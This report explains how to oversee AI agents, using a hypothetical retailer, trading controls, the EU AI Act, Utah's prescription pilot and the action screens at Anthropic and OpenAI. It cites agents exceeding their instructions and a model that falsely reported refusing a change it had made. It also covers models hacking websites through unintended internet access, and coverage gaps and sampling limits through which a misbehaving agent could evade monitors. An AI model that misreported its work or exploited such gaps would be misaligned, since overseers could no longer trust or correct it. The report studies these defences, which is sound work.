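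A hard block is a limit that the trader cannot override. The rule requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and to have controls against orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or duplication. One of the SEC's examples is someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters two shares at $2,000. The broker must count orders toward the limit when they are entered rather than when they trade, because by then it may already owe the money.

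People still exercise judgement under this system when they set the limits in advance. The broker has to investigate each customer's finances and trading patterns, keep the limits up to date, and review the whole system at least once a year. With narrow exceptions, it must also control the limits itself. For the retailer, this would mean that neither the agent nor its supplier could raise the agent's spending limit. Surveillance for fraud, which takes more thought, can happen after the trade.

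A limit set too high is of little use. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises US brokers, reports that some firms set unreasonable limits or could not justify their limits. It recommends a formal process for approving and recording each temporary increase and then restoring the old limit. The retailer will need a similar process for the January sales.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

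The EU AI Act takes a broader approach for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it misbehaves, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. The article does not require anyone to approve every action, and the measures may vary with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context.

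Under Article 14, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, for instance by matching a face on camera, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The reason is the harm that a wrong match can do to the person, according to the passage of the Act's preamble quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. One of the two may be the person operating the system, but a second person who simply trusts the first adds no protection. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match could do a lot of damage in those settings, so the exception may remove the second check where it is most valuable.

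None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028. The retailer's customer-service agent probably falls outside the high-risk class, but an agent that decided which customers could buy on credit might fall inside it.

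### Confirmations and absolute limits in an agent product

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code separates actions that need a user's consent from those that the tool's automatic check may never approve. Sending code or passwords to an outside destination is in the second group. A user who wants to do this has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. Administrators can add prohibitions that apply even when someone in their own organisation asks for the action.

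When the check blocks something else, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. If it is running with nobody to ask, it shuts down instead. These limits stop an agent from trying variations until one gets through, although manual approval then depends on a person who may be less careful after hours of approving requests.

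The check interprets consent narrowly. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger and still accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed. A confirmation request is therefore more useful if it names the exact action. "Pay $5,000 to a new account ending in 4417? This cannot be undone" is much less ambiguous than "Shall I go ahead?"

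### Harmless steps that add up

If the retailer holds every payment above $3,200 for approval, an agent can pay $5,000 in ten instalments of $500 without triggering a hold. This is true whether an attacker told the agent to split the payment or a supplier sent ten invoices.

The first remedy is to limit totals as well as single actions. The SEC's rule does both, capping each customer's total exposure and checking orders placed over a short period. If the retailer also held any payment that took a recipient's weekly total above $1,000, the third instalment would go to a person. Reviewers would also have to check some additional payments to honest suppliers.

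A limit on total spending is harder to enforce when several copies of an agent work at once. The SEC gives the example of a broker that sets a customer's limit at $1 million across five exchanges. The broker may allow $200,000 on each, but it cannot then raise the limit on one exchange because the customer has spent less on another. If five copies of the retailer's agent each have the full limit and count only their own payments, together they can spend five times the intended amount. They need either a shared running total or a fifth of the limit each.

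A total doesn't help when the steps are of different kinds. An agent might change a customer's email address, reset the password and then send a refund to a new card, and each step could be normal on its own. The test has to cover the sequence, for example by holding any refund that follows a change of contact details. Claude Code's check treats commands joined together as one action, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the check evaluates the program's contents. It also examines tasks that one agent hands to another, because the second agent receives them as if they were the user's instructions. These rules catch only the combinations that somebody has anticipated, so reviewers still need to read some whole conversations.

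### Mislabelled actions

An action can also go unreviewed because it is mislabeled. The agent might record a payout to an outsider as a "refund adjustment", or one tool might handle both store credit and bank transfers. In an extreme case from Khurdi's tests, the model wrote that it had refused a change it had actually made.

Software should therefore test what an action will do, regardless of what the agent calls it. For a payment, it can read the amount and destination from the request that goes to the bank. Anthropic's check also excludes the agent's explanations and tool results, since either could lead to a bad decision. Including them made the check worse at catching agents that had exceeded their instructions. Without them, however, the check cannot determine whether the agent looked up an order number or invented it.

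Exemptions need the same scrutiny. FINRA criticises brokers for leaving certain types of order out of their price controls. In automatic mode, Claude Code suspends users' own permission rules that are broad enough to let almost any command skip the check.

Comparing complete records is a much better way to find rare mislabelled payments than random sampling. Once a week, the retailer can take the bank's list of outgoing payments and look for an approval to match each one above the threshold. A program can do this because it takes no judgement. Any payment above the threshold without an approval reveals a gap in the test.

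### Lists too long to read

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority, a UK regulator, fined the firm, and its *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the order system produced 711 alerts in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 were hard blocks. The trader overrode the rest, which were soft blocks, without reading them all, as the system allowed. The firm's controls stopped $255 billion of the order, according to the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, but the remainder went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it.

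A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped all of it, which the 646 warnings failed to do. The same desk in New York had such a block. One monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and another team failed to react to 284 alerts about very large ones.

EU governments faced this problem when they negotiated the aviation reporting law. A paper from the Council of the European Union (2013) recorded the objection that more reports would only make analysis harder, especially in France, which already had a great many. Most governments replied that a narrower law might leave significant safety information unreported. Both concerns are legitimate. For systems of many AI agents, Reid and colleagues list a possible failure in which oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

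Under the decision rule, adding too many trivial items to the list can make even the most important reviews not worth doing. Reviewing the $5,000 payout costs $4.50 and prevents $7.00 of expected loss at a catch rate of 70%. If the retailer adds so many trivial items that reviewers' attention slips and the catch rate falls to 40%, the same review prevents only $4.00 of expected loss, which is less than it costs. Adding all 1,000 weekly refunds to the 160 irreversible actions would also require more than twice the 500 reviews that staff can manage, leaving none for random sampling.

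If nobody should ever approve an action, the retailer can replace the review with a hard block or take the tool away from the agent. When many alerts have the same cause, it can show reviewers one summary with the total at the top, and it can put the largest amounts first. For soft blocks, FINRA recommends that staff follow written steps and record why they released an order, and that a supervisor check the reasons separately. Writing a reason takes longer than clicking a button, which makes it harder to approve hundreds of alerts at once without checking them. If every reason is the same few words, the supervisor has good grounds to shorten the list of actions that always go to a person.

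## Screening every action automatically and sending some to people

Random sampling finds few errors, and reviewers tire when many actions need their approval. Software can instead examine every action and send people only the ones that look wrong. Airlines were doing this long before AI agents existed.

### Recorded flights and market alerts

An airliner records hundreds of measurements during each flight, such as speed, height, bank angle and engine settings. Under flight data monitoring, the airline collects the recordings from nearly every flight, and software flags events that exceed set limits, for example a fast approach or a hard landing. Analysts check that the event really happened, because a faulty sensor can make a normal approach look like a bad one. Most events then go into the airline's statistics without the pilots' names. If the analysts need to know more, a trusted person,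 often from the pilots' union, can look up the crew and contact them in confidence. International standards require these programmes for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes, although US airlines take part voluntarily.

Flight data monitoring covers far more flights than the few hundred that LOSA observers can watch, but an analyst has to ask the pilots to learn why they continued a fast approach. The method also needs numerical limits. The retailer can set a few, such as a rule that no refund may exceed the price of the order, but no numerical limit will reveal that the customer meant the kettle and not the toaster.

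Banks, brokers and exchanges face this kind of ambiguity in market surveillance, where software searches orders and trades for signs of manipulation. One sign is a trader repeatedly placing large orders and cancelling them before they trade, which may mislead others about demand. Each alert goes to an analyst, who looks for an innocent explanation and either closes the alert or reports the trader to the regulator. EU rules require human analysis as well as monitoring, since the same orders can be honest or dishonest depending on the trader's intention. Usually nobody finds out when an analyst wrongly closes an alert, and the retailer would likewise rarely learn that a reviewer had wrongly cleared a flag.

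### What AI screens catch

The automatic check in Claude Code has two stages. First, an AI model gives a one-word answer on whether to block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is yes, the model reviews the action again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The second stage takes more time and computing power, but few actions need it.

Anthropic measured false flags on 10,000 real actions by agents its employees were using. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%, or about 40. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, on a set of 52 from real sessions.

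A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic also took these 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a screen to catch.

OpenAI has a similar screen for its coding agent, Codex. The agent normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands but cannot use the internet. The screen examines only actions that would go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The screen approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four refusals the agent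 found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without the screen, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

The two companies report these miss rates:

| Test | Cases | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: actions from real sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic: invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI: invented cases of an agent doing more than it was asked | Not given | 9.7% |
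| OpenAI: invented prompt injections | Not given | 0.7% |

Anthropic's screen did much better on the invented cases than on the real ones, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's miss rate also depends on what counts as dangerous. It was 0.7% for attacks that run outside code, leak secrets or upload data, but rose to 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues included deletions and tampering. However, they often thought the screen was right to allow the additional cases because these were not serious enough to block.

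False flags are hard to count for a similar reason. OpenAI's screen approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% look like false flags, but some may have been dangerous actions that users wrongly approved, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

### The retailer's screen in numbers

Suppose the retailer screens its 19,840 reversible actions a week and its screen has the same error rates as Anthropic's. The 160 irreversible actions still go to a person. If *p* is the agent's error rate, *c* the screen's catch rate and *f* its false-flag rate, the share of flags that are right is

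*pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With an error rate of one in 500, the two versions of the screen would give these weekly results:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 37 | 33 |
| Errors missed | 3 | 7 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 1,683 | 79 |
| Total flags | 1,720 | 112 |
| Share of flags that are right | 2% | About 30% |

The first stage alone would produce five times as many flags as the 340 that staff can review. Adding the second stage means missing about four more errors a week, but staff can check all the flags that remain.

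Most flags are false, even though the screen wrongly flags only one harmless action in 250, because harmless actions outnumber errors by about 500 to one. If the agent improved to one error in 1,000 actions, the same screen would produce 96 flags a week, of which only 17% would be right. A manager who judged the screen by that percentage would mistakenly think it had got worse.

If the error rate rose to 2%, the screen would produce about 407 flags, and 81% of them would be right. Staff could not review them all in a week. This shortage of reviewers would come when their work mattered most, so the retailer needs to decide beforehand how to respond, for example by holding the unreviewed actions or taking the agent out of service.

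In a normal week, though, the benefit is large. The 112 flagged actions contain 33 errors, compared with 0.7 on average in a random sample of 340. If the retailer holds each flagged action until someone has reviewed it, staff can prevent those errors, but 79 customers a week whose requests were fine will also have to wait.

Reviewers also have to recognise the errors the screen flags. If they catch 70%, they will miss ten of the 33, which is more than the seven the screen misses, and 17 of the 40 errors will go undetected. Reviewers may do better on flagged actions, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common. They may do worse on unflagged actions, of which only about one in 2,900 is an error.

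The retailer could reduce this difference by putting flagged and unflagged actions in one queue without labeling them. About one action in ten would then be an error, and reviewers could not assume that an action was safe because the screen had not flagged it. They would start without the screen's explanation of what looked wrong, which might have saved them time, but the software could show it after they give a first opinion.

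### Sampling the actions that the screen passes

After checking 112 flags, the staff have 228 reviews left for the 19,728 unflagged actions. If they choose actions at random and never overlook an error, they will find one that the screen missed about once every 13 weeks. If they notice only 70% of the errors in the actions they review, they will find one about every 18 weeks.

Sampling finds few errors for the work involved, but it can find errors that the screen misses. A retailer that reviewed only flagged actions would know about the 33 errors its screen had caught but not the seven it had missed, and might conclude that the screen caught everything. The smear laboratories in the United States overestimated their sensitivity for much the same reason. The retailer also couldn't interpret a fall in the number of flags. The agent might have improved, or the screen might have stopped recognising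 some kind of error, perhaps after an update.

Random reviews provide only a loose check on how many errors the screen misses. Thirteen weeks without finding an error would give 2,964 clean reviews, but by the rule of three, the error rate among unflagged actions could still be as high as 0.1%, or 20 missed errors a week. Since the screen catches 33 a week, it could be missing more than a third of all errors.

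The retailer can find more missed errors with the same 228 reviews by choosing most of them from actions that the screen's first stage flagged and its second stage cleared. In Anthropic's test, most of the dangerous actions that got through were of this kind. At the retailer, about four of the seven missed errors would be among some 1,600 such actions, and the other three among 18,100 that the first stage never flagged. If staff reviewed 188 of the first group and 40 of the second, they would find a missed error about every two weeks instead of every 13.

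This estimate relies on a few misses in Anthropic's small test, so the retailer would have to check it against its own results. The retailer should also keep reviewing some actions from the larger group. If the agent develops a fault that neither stage recognises, staff can discover it only through those 40 reviews or customers' complaints.

Planted errors can test the screen as well as the reviewers. If the retailer passes 60 planted errors through the screen and the screen misses ten, the retailer can estimate the miss rate within a month, whereas random reviews would take years to find ten misses. But staff can only plant the kinds of errors they have thought of, so planted errors cannot replace the random reviews.

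### How few cases reach a person at AI companies

AI companies use agents heavily in their own research and programming, and they rely on automatic screens to monitor them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the available figures from the companies' own reports on how much of this work people review. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has tested both Anthropic's and OpenAI's screens, and they want governments to require more disclosure.

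OpenAI's screen escalated about 1,000 cases out of tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task), or between 0.001% and 0.01%. Anthropic's screens flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, or one to two in every thousand. Software filters and summarises these flags, and people review about 50 cases a week, or about one for every 2,000 flags. At that rate, the retailer's staff would review one flagged action every 18 weeks.

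The usefulness of a random sample depends mostly on its size, not on the percentage it covers, so 50 randomly chosen transcripts a week would at least show how often common problems occur. But the 50 cases that people review at Anthropic each week are the ones left after filtering, so reviewers learn little from them about the other 99,950 flags. If one in 1,000 of those were serious, people would miss about 100 serious cases a week, twice the total number they review.

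Reviewers would need to check 3,000 discarded flags at random and find no serious cases to rule out a rate above one in 1,000. At 50 a week, this would take more than a year, even if they did nothing else. The filter may well make the risk much smaller, but Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it has not extensively evaluated its summarising and human review steps. They propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and measuring the share that gets past both the screens and the people. This would test the whole process, whereas their own organisation's tests of the two companies' screens measured only the automatic part.

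Speed also matters. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time it takes to flag a problem, to have a person look at the flag, and to fix the problem. In one incident at OpenAI, the screen flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the agent. A faster screen would have helped little, but clear authority to stop the agent, or a rule that pauses it during the review, might have saved most of those two and a half hours.

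At Anthropic, reviews almost always happen within a week. Pistillo and colleagues point out that if an incident produced 5,000 flags, clearing them at 50 a week would take nearly two years. They acknowledge that reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency. Many of the flags might also have the same cause. But the calculation shows why a company needs a way to stop an agent before anyone has read all the flags.

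### When the screen covers only part of the traffic

A screen can also miss an action by never examining it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the site ai.rud.is, lists the rates at which two of Anthropic's screens sample the company's internal traffic. Both screens run after the model has acted. One examines only what the model wrote, and the other also examines what the model was responding to. The last column below shows how many times an action would have to occur for a screen to have at least an even chance of examining it at least once, if the screen sampled each occurrence independently.

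| Internal traffic | Share screened | Times it must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from common agent systems | 100% | 1 |
| Tool uses with a significant effect, by common coding agents | 25% | 3 |
| Replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 14 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 347 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 3,466 |

It makes sense to screen significant tool uses more heavily than other traffic, just as the retailer reviews more refunds than lookups. A 0.2% screening rate is enough to detect a common habit in millions of transcripts, but a single disastrous action would go unexamined 499 times out of 500. About half of the text from the common agent systems does reach the fuller of the two screens at some point.

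Accidental gaps in screening are more troubling than low coverage that a company has chosen and can state and defend. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's screens for help with biological weapons did not run on chats with the people it paid to give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so nobody could find the suspicious exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts. The same mistake could disable a screen on an agent's actions as well as on chats. If the setting had switched off only the blocking, the recorded flags could have exposed the gap much sooner.

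Banks have had similar gaps. In March 2024, US regulators fined JPMorgan Chase about $348 million for failing to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 trading venues.

Screening every action does not help if the screen isn't designed to detect the right problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models. He points to 141,006 test runs in which models had internet access that Anthropic had not intended, including three in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a screen it has since added to detect unexpected internet access, among other things. The screen blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts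 a person.

The retailer can check whether the screen examines every action by comparing two counts. If its order, payment and customer systems recorded 20,000 actions by the agent in a week but the screen examined only 19,000, then 1,000 bypassed it, and a person should find out which tools they came from.

### Choosing how many cases to send to people

Many screens produce a score, and a business has to choose the score at which a case goes to a person. An agent's own confidence can serve as that score. Chatrath and colleagues tested READY, a method for choosing this threshold, in their study of agents that audit patient records. One audit checked whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence as a percentage.

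The researchers then took these steps:

1. They divided the 750 cases at random into two sets of 375.
2. On the first set, they tried different confidence thresholds for each system. Verdicts at or above the threshold would stand, and the rest would go to a clinician. The agents had already finished their work, so the researchers could reuse the same results for every threshold.
3. They selected the cheapest threshold that met a reliability target. Since they assumed that every review cost the same, this was the one that sent the fewest cases to clinicians. They aimed five percentage points above the target, because a threshold that barely succeeds on one set of cases often fails on the next.
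4. They fixed the threshold and applied it to the second set. A system passed only if the lower limit of the estimated reliability, at 95% confidence, also met the target.

The reliability of the agent and clinicians together is

*R* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

where *s* is the share of verdicts that stand without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that clinicians get right. The main analysis assumes that *h* is 90%.

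The two systems that were almost equally accurate alone but needed different amounts of review to reach 76% were GPT-5.4, at 39.2% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5, at 29.6%. On the second set, their estimated reliability was

GPT-5.4: 0.608 × 0.782 + 0.392 × 0.9 = 0.828

Sonnet 5: 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.9 = 0.856

Sonnet 5 did better with fewer reviews because its confidence better indicated which of its verdicts were wrong. A randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

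The threshold selected for GLM-5.2 on the first set of cases failed on the second. It sent only 10.9% of cases to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but the lower limit of that estimate was too low, at 72.5%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used only five different confidence values, no threshold short of reviewing everything met the requirement on the first set. Across all the targets the researchers tried, 95% of the selected thresholds passed the second test, compared with 46% when they left out the margin of five percentage points.

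The amount of review also depends heavily on how accurate the clinicians are. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the procedure with different assumptions for the same target of 76%:

| Assumed accuracy of clinicians | Review needed: GPT-5.4 | Review needed: Sonnet 5 | Review needed: GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% | 100% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% | 67.2% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 49.1% |
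| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% | 39.5% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% | 36.3% |

When clinicians make more mistakes, each review improves the result less, so the agent needs more reviews to reach the same target. Some figures repeat from one row to the next because each system used a limited number of confidence values, and its threshold could only move between them.

No clinician reviewed these cases, so the 90% accuracy is an assumption. It may be too high, because clinicians would get the cases that the agent was least sure about, and those may be hard for people too. The researchers calculated how accurate clinicians would have to be for each chosen threshold to pass. Sonnet 5's threshold would still pass if clinicians were right in 67.7% of the cases they reviewed. GPT-5.4's would need 80.5%, which leaves much less room for mistakes by tired or inexperienced reviewers.

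The comparison between the two agents also depends on what counts as success. When the researchers required a correct verdict and no serious fault in how the agent reached it, 46.9% of GPT-5.4's cases and 41.6% of Sonnet 5's needed review. The gap narrowed from nearly ten percentage points to about five.

A simpler rule worked about as well as confidence alone. Agents could answer that a case was indeterminate, and those answers were right much less often than a yes or no. The researchers tried sending all of them to clinicians and applying a confidence threshold to the rest. Averaged over all the systems and targets, clinicians then had to review 48.9% of cases instead of 53.0%, although the researchers had expected this approach to waste reviews. The retailer could likewise combine a category, such as refunds without an order number, with a score from its screen.

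The retailer would need a much larger test before relying on such a threshold. Its agent already makes errors in only 0.2% of reversible actions, and finding no errors in 375 actions would show only that the error rate was below 0.8%. To show that the error rate is below 0.1% among the actions it would leave unreviewed, the retailer would need to check 3,000 of them and find no errors. At 340 reviews a week, that would take its staff almost nine weeks.

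## Reducing review as a good record builds up, and restoring it

If the retailer always reviewed the same share of its agent's actions, it would check a version with a long clean record as heavily as one installed the day before. It could use its 340 random reviews better by reviewing less where the record is good and more again when errors appear. Manufacturers worked out rules for this in the 1940s.

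### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan in 1943 for goods that come off a production line one at a time. The inspector follows three steps:

1. Inspect every item until *i* items in a row are good.
2. Then inspect a fraction *f* of the items, chosen at random.
3. On finding a defective item, go back to step 1.

If a share *p* of the items is defective, a spell of full inspection lasts (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁱ) ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ) items on average, and a spell of sampling lasts 1 ÷ (*fp*). Combining the two gives the average share inspected:

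*f* ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

With *i* = 100 and *f* = 5%, the plan works out as follows:

| Error rate | Average spell of full inspection | Average spell of sampling | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 111 items | 10,000 items | 6% |
| 2% | 327 items | 1,000 items | 28% |

Inspection increases when quality falls, without anyone first having to estimate the error rate, but the increase is not immediate. If the agent's error rate jumped to 2% during sampling, reviewers would find a harmful error after 1,000 actions on average, or about a third of a day. By then the agent would have made about 20 harmful errors, 19 of them unreviewed.

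The plan also limits how many defects get through. If inspectors replace every defective item they find, defects average at most about 1.5% of outgoing items with these settings, however bad the line is, because a worse line gets more inspection. That limit is too loose for the retailer. Lowering it to 0.2% at the same sampling rate would require about 760 good actions in a row before sampling began, and staff who can review only 1.7% of all actions would have to review 19%, even if the error rate stayed at 0.2%.

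These figures assume that inspectors never miss a defect. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, an agent with a 2% error rate has 13% of its actions reviewed instead of 28%. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the share falls to 6.5%, hardly more than for a good agent. Missed errors therefore reduce the amount of review, which is a strong reason to test reviewers with planted errors before relying on such a plan.

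The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If they are, an agent with a 2% error rate has a 13% chance of completing 100 actions without an error. If the actions instead come in conversations of four that are either all right or all wrong, the 100 actions amount to only 25 independent trials, and the chance rises to 60%.

Dodge's limit of 1.5% also requires a steady error rate. In 1953 the statistician Gerald Lieberman worked out what could happen without one, if a line made no defective items under full inspection and only defective items under sampling. With these settings, 19 defects get through for every 120 items, or about 16%. No ordinary machine behaves like this, but an AI agent might come closer if it could tell when people were checking its work. The retailer should therefore keep the current level of review out of the agent's instructions and any record it can read.

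### Switching rules for batches

Under Dodge's plan, one defect cancels the whole record. A variant that he and Mary Torrey published in 1951 returns to full inspection only if a second defect turns up soon after the first. ISO 2859-1, an international standard for sampling goods in batches, also uses several results together. Its 1999 edition has three levels of inspection, and inspection starts at the normal level.

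| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | Usually 10 or 15 batches in a row pass, production is steady, and the responsible authority agrees |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to a complete stop | Five batches fail under tightened inspection |

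The shorter route to reduced inspection takes 10 batches. It is for larger samples, and each batch must also pass a stricter limit. Reduced inspection generally uses a sample about 40% of the normal size. Tightened inspection often keeps the sample the same size but allows fewer defects. For example, with a quality limit of 1% and a sample of 125, a batch passes with up to three defects under normal inspection and up to two under tightened inspection.

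The rules make it much easier to lose reduced inspection than to earn it. If a supplier does not improve, the customer stops accepting its goods after five failures, until the supplier has fixed the cause. Dodge's basic plan has no such step, so inspectors could go on sorting out bad items indefinitely.

The retailer could treat each week as a batch that fails if the 340 random reviews find two or more harmful errors, the same threshold suggested earlier for starting an investigation. An agent with an error rate of 0.2% would then need more than a year on average to pass 15 weeks in a row, and one with a rate of 0.1% would need about five months. If the rate rose to 1%, two failures would usually occur within two or three weeks. Review of a good agent would fall slowly under this rule, but weekly samples with so few errors give the retailer little basis for reducing it faster.

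### Wald's sequential test

A retailer can sometimes decide sooner if it evaluates the evidence after every review instead of waiting for a fixed sample. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed a test for this during the Second World War. The retailer chooses an acceptable error rate, *p*₀, and an unacceptable one, *p*₁, along with the risk it will accept of each kind of wrong decision. It starts with a score of 1. After each review that finds an error, it multiplies the score by

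*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀

and after each review that finds none, by

(1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − *p*₀)

The score is the probability of the results so far under the bad rate divided by their probability under the good rate. If both risks are 5%, the retailer rejects the agent when the score reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and accepts it when the score falls to 1/19.

If the retailer treats an error rate of 0.2% as acceptable and 1% as unacceptable, each error multiplies the score by five and each clean review multiplies it by about 0.992. The retailer can accept the agent after 366 reviews without an error, which is just over a week's work. Each error postpones acceptance by about 200 reviews, and three errors in the first 230 lead to rejection. A fixed sample with the same risks would take a little over 900 reviews. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test takes about 550 on average if the agent is good and 330 if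 it is bad.

The manager has to set the stopping limits before the first review. A manager who checks an ordinary test every week and stops as soon as the result looks good will approve bad agents more often than the stated 5%. Wald's limits allow for this repeated checking but not for errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch half of the errors, an agent with a 1% error rate appears to have a rate of 0.5% and passes about half the time.

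The test also ends once the retailer has accepted the agent, although the agent may get worse later. In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a continuous version, now called a cumulative sum chart. The retailer resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, and restores full review if the score rises past a chosen limit. Because of the resets, it takes no more errors to return to full review after a year of clean reviews than after a week.

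### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah began to let an AI system from Doctronic, a telehealth company, renew prescriptions under a plan that reduces doctors' review in stages. The patient proves their identity, photographs the old label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The stages come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed the previous October for a 12-month term:

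| Stage | Cases | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since made the first step harder. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system must now complete 250 prescriptions within a medication group before that group can advance, and the state must approve the move. Under the original terms, antidepressants could have advanced on the record of 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure tablets.

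The system may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The pilot also excludes injectables and ADHD medicines, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The pilot began with about 190 drugs, but the state later removed butalbital, used for headaches, and flecainide, used for irregular heartbeats.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The system passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor, who thought the system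 was overcautious in 31% of those requests.

The 97% figure is generous because it counts a renewal as correct if either doctor approves it. Utah argues that doctors also disagree with each other. In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, the state reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with one another. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small. The state has started an independent evaluation.

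As a rough estimate from these figures, if 1,000 patients each made one request in the second stage, the system would approve about 720, and a doctor would have wanted more information first in about 65 of those. The pharmacy would receive all 65 before a doctor had seen them. Most would probably do no harm. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. But outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses.

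A first stage of 250 cases can reveal common faults but not rare ones. Even if none of the 250 renewals were harmful, the true rate of harm could be as high as 1.2%. The third stage is even weaker at finding rare faults. If five of the 1,000 prescriptions renewed in a month were harmful, a 5% sample would have a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample would have a 41% chance.

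The sharpest criticism came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which on 20 April asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. Its members objected that they had learned of the pilot only once it was running. They also argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement, since a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the request in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a doctor was still approving every renewal. This is a good answer for the first stage, but the board's argument about clinical judgement applies mainly to the later stages.

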